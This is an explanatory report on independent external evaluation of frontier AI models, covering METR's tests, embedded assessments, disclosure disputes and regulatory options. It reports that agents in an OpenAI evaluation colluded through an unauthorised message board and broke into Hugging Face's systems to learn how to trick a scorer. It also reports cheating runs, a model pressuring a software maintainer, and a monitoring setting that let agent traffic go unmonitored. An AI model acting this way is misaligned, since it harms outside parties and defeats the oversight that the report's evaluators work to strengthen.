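# Independent external evaluation of AI models: when it should be mandatory, when voluntary, and whether open-source models should be exempt

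## What is external evaluation of an AI model, and who does it?

External evaluation of an AI model is testing by people independent of the company that developed it. They may measure what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards resist attempts to get round them. The debate over whether such testing should be compulsory concerns general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Nobody can list in advance everything such a model will end up doing. Most existing standards for managing AI risk, however, assume a system with a narrow purpose, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

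Lawmakers usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to identify the few models that could do serious harm. US laws generally treat a model as a "frontier model" above 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25, so it covers more models. Developers can count operations before testing a model, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, but compute is only a proxy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines frontier AI by performance, including any model no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. A fixed compute threshold catches more models as training gets cheaper, but it misses any model that reaches the same ability with less compute. A performance threshold that moves with the field lets older models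 drop out, even though they are as capable as before.

### Four kinds of assessment

People who call for "third-party assessment" can mean different things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses the phrase for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a model or system. The phrase covers at least four activities.

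Testers try to find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. At a minimum, they need to send the model requests and read its replies, usually through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model). Serious tests of dangerous abilities need more access, such as to a helpful-only version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) adds data and computing power to these needs and suggests that the three can partly substitute for one another. It describes an "exchange rate" between them, so an auditor who cannot see a model's internals might bargain for more data or computing power instead.

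A compliance audit checks whether the developer does what the law, or its own published safety framework, says it should. The auditor needs records and people to interview, but may never use the model itself. A bill in the New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), provides for third parties to verify that large developers comply with transparency and safety requirements. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom dismisses this kind of audit as a check of paperwork and calls for a "crash-test of the product". Fathom campaigns for independent verifiers, so it is not neutral, and the comparison is a little unfair because a crash test would not reveal that a developer had skipped safety checks it promised to run.

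Embedded assessment places outsiders inside the company, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. It suits questions about the developer's own conduct, above all how it uses and supervises its models internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first case. In March 2026, one staff member of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found, among other things, that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify agents' traffic, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. A tester with only API access would have had little chance of finding this flaw.

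Government testing usually concerns national security, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. State testers can draw on classified knowledge that companies and non-profits don't have. The UK's AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These cover tests before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since August 2024, and CAISI has renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to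 MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

Some work doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. METR has also reviewed the section on automated research in a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. It checked whether the company's argument held up, which is neither testing the model nor auditing against a rule. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks the important distinction is between generating facts by running tests and analysing evidence that somebody else produced. The two take different skills, and Shlegeris finds it odd that writers on auditing so often merge them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, sorts assessments by whether they confirm the developer's results, probe the model with different methods, or supply expertise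 the developer lacks. An outsider who supplies expertise is closer to a contractor than to a check on the company.

### One test, step by step

In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that OpenAI was about to release. In its report, METR was unusually open about how it carried out the test.

METR first limited its evaluation to two dangers: that models OpenAI might build over the next six months could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or that they could acquire the resources to keep running on their own and evade shutdown. It did not cover biological or chemical weapons, other misuse, persuasion, or the model's alignment, which is roughly whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended. A reassuring report would therefore mean only that these two dangers looked remote, not that the model was safe.

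OpenAI gave METR access to an early checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in development) on 4 November, and a day later to a version with visible reasoning (the working notes a model writes before it answers). It provided a newer checkpoint on the 7th and said on the 11th that this one was final. On the 12th it warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th. It had also sent questions about things it could not observe, such as whether OpenAI had trained the model in ways that would encourage it to hide its reasoning. OpenAI said it had not. METR assumed OpenAI's answers were true and did not verify them.

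The next step is elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do, so that a low score reflects the model rather than a poor test. METR allowed 32 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, its highest limit to date, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and work through a long task, and got worse results than with its own. It found no signs in 81 transcripts that the model was underperforming on purpose, though it called this evidence weak.

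METR scored GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks, nearly all in software and AI research, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person would take. It then fitted a logistic curve to the model's success rate against task length. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR estimated it at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

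Such an estimate depends heavily on judgement. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, staff confirmed 14, and METR scored those as failures. Scoring them as successes would have given about 3 hours 50 minutes, which makes no important difference. The same choice mattered far more for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) put at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

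To assess danger from the score, METR projected its trend forward to a pessimistic time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and concluded that even 20 hours would be less than either danger requires. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report's text. METR says they were checking for confidential material and that no conclusion changed. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

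The developer decides whether to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a process in which the developer weighs whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with outside findings as one input. Under Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the decision, then share it and any external feedback with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. An evaluator with serious concerns can't veto the release, but it can tell the developer and, if the contract allows, the public.

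### Who the evaluators are

Non-profits do much of the best-known work. METR focuses on models that act autonomously, and SecureBio on biology. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its assessments, though developers give it free access and tokens. Commercial evaluators charge a fee, as Underwriters Laboratories does for testing consumer products. Academic groups mostly study models that are already on sale, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes outside researchers as often limited to sending prompts and reading answers. Government institutes can offer security clearances, but they answer to politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (November 2026) reported that officials at the American centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked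 to report informally to a White House office.

Who counts as "independent" is less clear than these labels suggest. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had its red team (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) spend weeks on GPT-5 before its release, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's models, and both are skilled testers with an obvious commercial interest. The Frontier Model Forum would even let a developer's own staff carry out some open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original tests, though the definition used here counts that as internal review.

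### Open weights and open source

A trained model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Many leading developers keep their weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. An open-source model must also come with a free licence for the weights and further information about how the developer made it. Some people insist that this information include the training data itself, while others would accept a good description of the data. Many models that people call open-source are only open-weight.

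The difference matters for evaluation because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission. METR lists three reports, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, that it produced with no company involvement. Before release, though, an open-weight developer controls access as any other developer does, so outside scrutiny depends on its invitation. OpenAI invited third parties to review its safety work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model. After release, the developer cannot recall the copies. Brundage and colleagues restrict their auditing proposal to closed models and say that only part of it carries over to open-weight ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill, counts making a model available for copying or modification as deploying it, so its definition of deployment includes open-weight releases.

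### From voluntary to mandatory

Arrangements also differ in how free the developer is to refuse. Ad hoc deals, like the one behind METR's test, are the loosest. Each is a private contract, and Brundage and colleagues found that regulators and the public rarely see the terms. Testing by the American government is also voluntary. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The White House did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

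Public commitments bind a little more, since a company that breaks one has to explain itself, but they tend to be loosely worded. Charnock and colleagues quote the companies' safety frameworks, in which OpenAI promises outside evaluation "when available and feasible" and Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate". In 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI went further and committed their companies to hosting embedded evaluators.

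Developers of general-purpose AI models can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but those that sign commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Signing is also a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act, so the choice is not entirely free.

Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. The audit covers compliance with the law's own requirements, whereas the less binding European code calls for tests of the model. A strict mandate can therefore require only a shallow check. California instead regulates the assessors, through SB 813, which became law in September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill describes a state commission that would write standards for AI auditors,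 some covering minimum legal compliance and others a more demanding level of safety.

The strictest arrangement keeps a product off the market until an authority approves it. The United States has required this for medicines since shortly after 1937, when a toxic preparation of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. American proposals for AI are less strict, to varying degrees. According to Fathom, a bill known as GAAIA would let attorneys general ask a court to halt a dangerous deployment, Anthropic has argued that government should be able to block or deter a deployment that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, and OpenAI would give the government an advisory role.

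## Why have outsiders test a model that its developer has already tested?

A developer knows its own model better than any outsider, has more computing power to test it with, and doesn't have to negotiate for access. Having outsiders test the model again costs money and can delay its release. Supporters of outside testing give several reasons for doing it anyway, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Some of these reasons assume that developers may make their results look better than they are, while others would apply even if the developer were honest.

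### Conflict of interest

A developer that finds a serious danger in its model may have to postpone a product or pay for better safeguards, so it has a reason not to look very hard. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) likens internal testing to letting companies set and mark their own exam. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information would not solve the problem, because many details of safety work should stay confidential and are hard to interpret without expertise.

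An incentive to shade results doesn't prove that anyone has done so. The most informative case so far is Anthropic's. The company publishes risk reports arguing that the danger from its models is low, and it has let METR check parts of them. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

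Anthropic's safety framework has an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so METR did not find it false. But the sentence left out how close that estimate was to two, and someone with only the public version couldn't have known. Either commercial pressure or ordinary caution might explain the wording.

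In May METR had found a plainer mistake in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample and its framing. METR said that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

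Both times, outsiders found fault with the developer's account but still agreed that the risk was low. That is a good reason not to accept a company's account without checking it, but it is weak evidence that companies hide dangers they know about.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's criticism of the August report came out of a larger project to find out how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the change was due to AI helping with the research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

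Much of the evidence they could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The comparison included models that Anthropic had never released, which METR placed on the timeline by the date most employees got access to them. These models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump and then continued at its old speed, a reading that *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out is possible from the public models alone. An outsider limited to public products would not have known about the internal models.

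The result is less certain than the confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

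Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. They gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work.

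Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers speed up. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered, but not what had been redacted. For example, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take that finding on trust.

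Anthropic also set limits on the work. It could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

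METR gave the public an estimate from people with less at stake than Anthropic. It did not find anything the company had missed, and Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety framework, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But an outside estimate has some value because, as *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes, the public has learned about AI and its risks mainly from the companies that build it.

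### Discretion over method

Another argument, from Soder and Oueslati, is that tests of general-purpose models leave the tester much freedom over method, which gives a biased tester many ways to tilt the outcome. The spread from 1.1 to 2.9 illustrates this. A company that preferred a low figure for its acceleration could have picked a defensible analysis near the bottom of METR's range and published it without saying anything untrue. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR scored cheating.

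Outsiders have the same freedom. METR's team was not unanimous about the acceleration, and a different evaluator might have chosen 1.4 as the headline figure. An outside test therefore isn't necessarily more accurate. It helps when the outsider has less reason to favour one answer and, as METR did, shows how much the answer depends on its choices.

Outsiders also have to be free to choose their methods. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria, rather than just confirm results on tests the company has picked. Some recent work falls short of this. In its pre-release assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days of API access to run a small number of tests itself, and Anthropic could edit the summary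 before METR signed it off. An assessment like this can catch a claim that doesn't fit the company's other figures, but it wouldn't reveal much if those figures were misleading.

### Blind spots

People who work together come to share assumptions, including about which dangers are worth testing for. This is a reason to have outsiders test a model even if its developer is honest, and the evidence for it is fairly good.

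In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR's main finding about Anthropic was this kind of partial acceleration. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research, but it isn't clear whether METR's objection had anything to do with the change.

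Outsiders have also found flaws in the systems that developers use to supervise their own AI agents. One was a setting in Anthropic's monitoring that caused it to misclassify agents' traffic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks on a similar exercise inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the monitoring OpenAI had in place up to 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. These are the clearest cases of outsiders finding something that the developer had missed. In both, the evaluators attacked a safeguard from inside the company rather than querying a finished model through an API.

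Other reviews found much less. METR (2026) read the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and judged that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. A review that finds little wrong is still useful to readers who would otherwise have only the company's word, though less so when the reviewers saw only the company's report.

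An outside team can have the same blind spots as the developer. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR understates the problem. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, while staff at the leading companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who often works with METR, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In this case, the insiders were more accurate. If the purpose is to find what a developer has overlooked, a second evaluator with a different background may be more useful than a longer evaluation by the first.

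### Harm to people who never agreed to the risk

A developer decides how much testing is enough by weighing the cost of testing against the harm it expects to suffer itself. But much of the harm would fall on other people, who, according to Brundage and colleagues, have little ability to examine or contest the risks they bear.

For example, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI then invited outsiders to find out why. Two METR staff and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) and the extract that beSpacific (2026) published under the same title. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the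 agents' unedited reasoning.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This finding is reassuring, and it is easier to believe from Greenblatt and METR than from OpenAI.

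The investigators also changed the account of the agents' motives. The Decoder, summarising what OpenAI had reported, wrote that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the evaluation's tasks. The investigators found that some did want solutions, but that the most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so as to trick it. Storing the solutions more securely would therefore not have removed the main motive.

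The investigators gave a credible account of what the agents did in one week and why, but did not judge OpenAI's part in what happened. They had agreed with OpenAI to leave out how well its safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, and whether the company's own inquiry and planned fixes were adequate. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. It also published its own report, which drew partly on the investigation and which the investigators did not see beforehand.

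METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents. It wants independent researchers to lead, or at least review, investigations of the most serious ones, The Decoder reports. American aviation has a stronger arrangement, in which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes without needing the manufacturer's consent.

The incident supports the claim that AI development can harm people who had no say in it. It doesn't fit the usual proposal for outside testing before release, because the model mainly responsible was an internal one and the harm happened during a test. Outside testing can also cause problems. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, although the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

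Harm to third parties doesn't by itself justify outside testing either, because a government could instead make developers pay for the damage they cause or require them to insure against it. But these remedies come after the harm is done, and they work best when the damage is small enough for the company to afford. For the catastrophes that worry people most, there is therefore a strong case for testing models in advance, and for not letting developers alone decide how much testing to do.

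### Results that other people can believe

Even an honest and careful developer may have trouble convincing customers, investors, insurers and regulators that its safeguards work, because a company with something to hide would offer the same assurances. Anthropic gives this as its reason for inviting outside evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It is therefore letting outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions.

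Soder and Oueslati argue that most customers who want such checks lack the bargaining power to get them from developers without a law. A carmaker can insist that its suppliers have their parts certified, but a small European software firm must accept a large AI developer's terms or go without. The small firm then carries the legal risk of building on a model that it can't inspect. They also argue that one test by the developer would cost little compared with training the model, and would spare many smaller companies from each doing their own.

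This is plausible, though Soder and Oueslati offer no evidence that firms are holding back from AI because it lacks outside tests, or that tests would change their minds. The published results also may not help these customers. A company building a customer-service product needs to know how often the model makes things up and whether it leaks data, and METR's work on automated research measures neither. That work is more obviously useful to regulators and investors, and METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

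### What other industries show

Advocates of mandatory testing often point out that other industries already require it. Soder and Oueslati cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as proof that companies can't be left to check themselves. These are odd examples, because the law already required outside checks on all three, and the checks failed.

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned slightly more from other work for Enron than from the audit. EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. *Financial Times* journalists had been raising doubts for years. After Enron, Congress restricted the other services auditors could sell their clients and created a public board to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues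 want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

Audits may still be useful despite such failures, because nobody can count the frauds that companies never attempted for fear of an auditor. Financial audits show that outsiders can read a company's confidential records and publish an opinion that strangers rely on. But accountants work to agreed standards, and a listed company has to publish the accounts that its auditor has checked. METR had no agreed way to measure acceleration, and readers got its opinion with most of the key evidence removed. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and place the best current practice at the lowest. They say that an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

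Aircraft certification is stricter, because an airline can't fly a new design until a regulator has approved it. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed within the next two years, killing 346 people. The agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and some of its officials did not know how powerful the new flight-control software had become. Even a regulator that can refuse approval can miss a fatal defect if it depends on the company for its information. METR also depended on the developer for information when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, and it had no power to refuse approval.

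The comparison with aircraft is limited because AI models change more often. An approved aircraft design stays much the same for years, whereas OpenAI changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max while METR was testing it. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers to compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank supervisor has legal authority, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

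For many medical devices, the EU requires approval from a private inspection company, which the manufacturer chooses and pays. One such company, Germany's TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of the French firm Poly Implant Prothèse, which was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. French government inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. The EU's highest court later ruled that these inspection companies have no general duty to test devices or make surprise visits, though they must act on signs of a problem. The case is a reason to test the product rather than check the paperwork. But a breast implant has one purpose and a known list of permitted materials, and no such list exists for a general-purpose AI model.

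Soder and Oueslati's closest parallel is the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes the largest online platforms pay for an independent audit every year. As with AI, the technology was commercially sensitive, a few large companies dominated the market, and hardly anyone had experience auditing them. The EU required audits anyway, which weakens the claim that a mandate must wait for a mature auditing profession. But these audits check whether services already in use comply with the law, so they provide little evidence of how well outsiders could find a rare and dangerous ability in a model before its release.

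A law can also require audits that change very little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools as a mandate apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior. It also warns that badly designed assessments can protect AI companies more than they protect the public.

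## How well has voluntary testing worked?

Nearly all the outside testing described so far happened because a developer agreed to it. Some people make a reasonable case for keeping it voluntary.

The best argument for keeping testing voluntary is that the methods are too new to write into law. If a legislature had required developers in late 2025 to have their models' time horizons measured, developers would now have to obtain a figure that METR itself didn't consider robust for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator working under a private agreement can drop a method that has stopped working.

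A poor test written into law can also be hard to remove. Once companies have designed their paperwork around it and auditors make money from it, both have a reason to defend it.

Private arrangements can also be quick. METR sent OpenAI its preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten days after first getting access. A review with a long fixed waiting period might end after the developer had moved on to another version.

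The last argument is that a company may trust an evaluator it invited more than an inspector who can fine it, and so show the evaluator more. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fear outsiders will uncover improprieties that cause legal or reputational trouble. This argument seems weaker than the others, since bank supervisors see plenty of confidential material and can also penalise the bank. Still, METR has read unredacted risk reports and agents' unedited reasoning without any legal power to demand them.

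None of this helps the public much unless developers do invite capable testers and then let them say what they found.

### Which developers let outsiders in

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers' outside testing with the standards in the EU's Code of Practice. The companies supplied some of the information themselves in a survey.

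| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Pre-release snapshots, through an API | Not given | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Helpful-only or base version | Two to three weeks | OpenAI approves pre-release findings; evaluators are free to publish tests of the released model |
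| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | API with safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Google's own experts write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Helpful-only or base version | More than five weeks | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Helpful-only or base version, no query limits | Not given | Evaluators, without approval, after release |
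| Meta, Llama 4; DeepSeek, R1; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

This shouldn't be read as a ranking. On paper, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai offered some of the most generous terms. But xAI didn't name its testers, so nobody can ask them what they did. Z.ai's tester answers to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Z.ai said only that the tests covered "general safety issues". OpenAI offered a shorter look, but to organisations that the public can identify, and METR published its full report on GPT-5. Outsiders may have tested the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models listed as "None mentioned", but unreported tests can't reassure the public.

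Google's outside testers chose their own methods. Google's staff then judged how severe the problems they found were and wrote them up, so the public got Google's interpretation of the testers' evidence.

Outsiders finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI's employees were already using it widely. That timing looks worse now than it did in 2025, because in July 2026 a model that OpenAI had not yet released did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face. By contrast, xAI and Z.ai both told the institute that outside testing of their models ended before broad internal use.

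Some companies have since given outside testers deeper access, as supporters of voluntary testing would expect. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR looked for signs that AI agents used inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. It stated that the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions, except where noted. Meta's participation is the clearest improvement, since the Future of Life Institute had found no mention of outside testing for Llama 4. xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part.

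Testers can also lose access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute is among the most experienced testers in the world, and ten months earlier it had appeared on both companies' lists. A company may have good reasons for refusing, but under a voluntary system it doesn't have to give them.

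### Who decides what the public reads

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies were meanwhile privately seeking considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks.

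The companies worried about trade secrets. An evaluator who works inside a developer will see how it trains its models, and might later take that knowledge to a rival. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second idea would protect secrets, but it would leave fewer evaluators who have seen several developers from the inside, and those people are best placed to notice when one developer is doing something unusual.

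Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, both competitors and people worried about runaway AI research would want to read evidence about how fast Anthropic is improving its models.

Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that demand, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knows choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators until they have learned how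 its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators may tell readers when it has made large cuts.

The story rests on anonymous sources, but these replies confirm much of it. A company that has the right to approve a newcomer's report has editorial control, even if it means the arrangement to be temporary. Reuters also said it had seen a contract under which some companies already let evaluators publish confidential details without consent. If so, those terms are far looser than the ones METR has worked under.

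On 15 October, two days after the story appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results. Six METR staff began working at Anthropic, which would have no veto over their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic could still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

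Three weeks later, METR published a heavily redacted study of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR stated its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their key findings, and Anthropic kept that promise in a narrow sense. But readers had little evidence for judging whether METR was right.

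### Evaluators inside the company

The September 2026 commitments also covered access for evaluators. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, and Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which is weaker than a commitment.

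The evaluators answered with conditions. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and the institute that Miles Brundage founded, published a letter signed by dozens of people, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signatories wanted:

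- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own risk assessors
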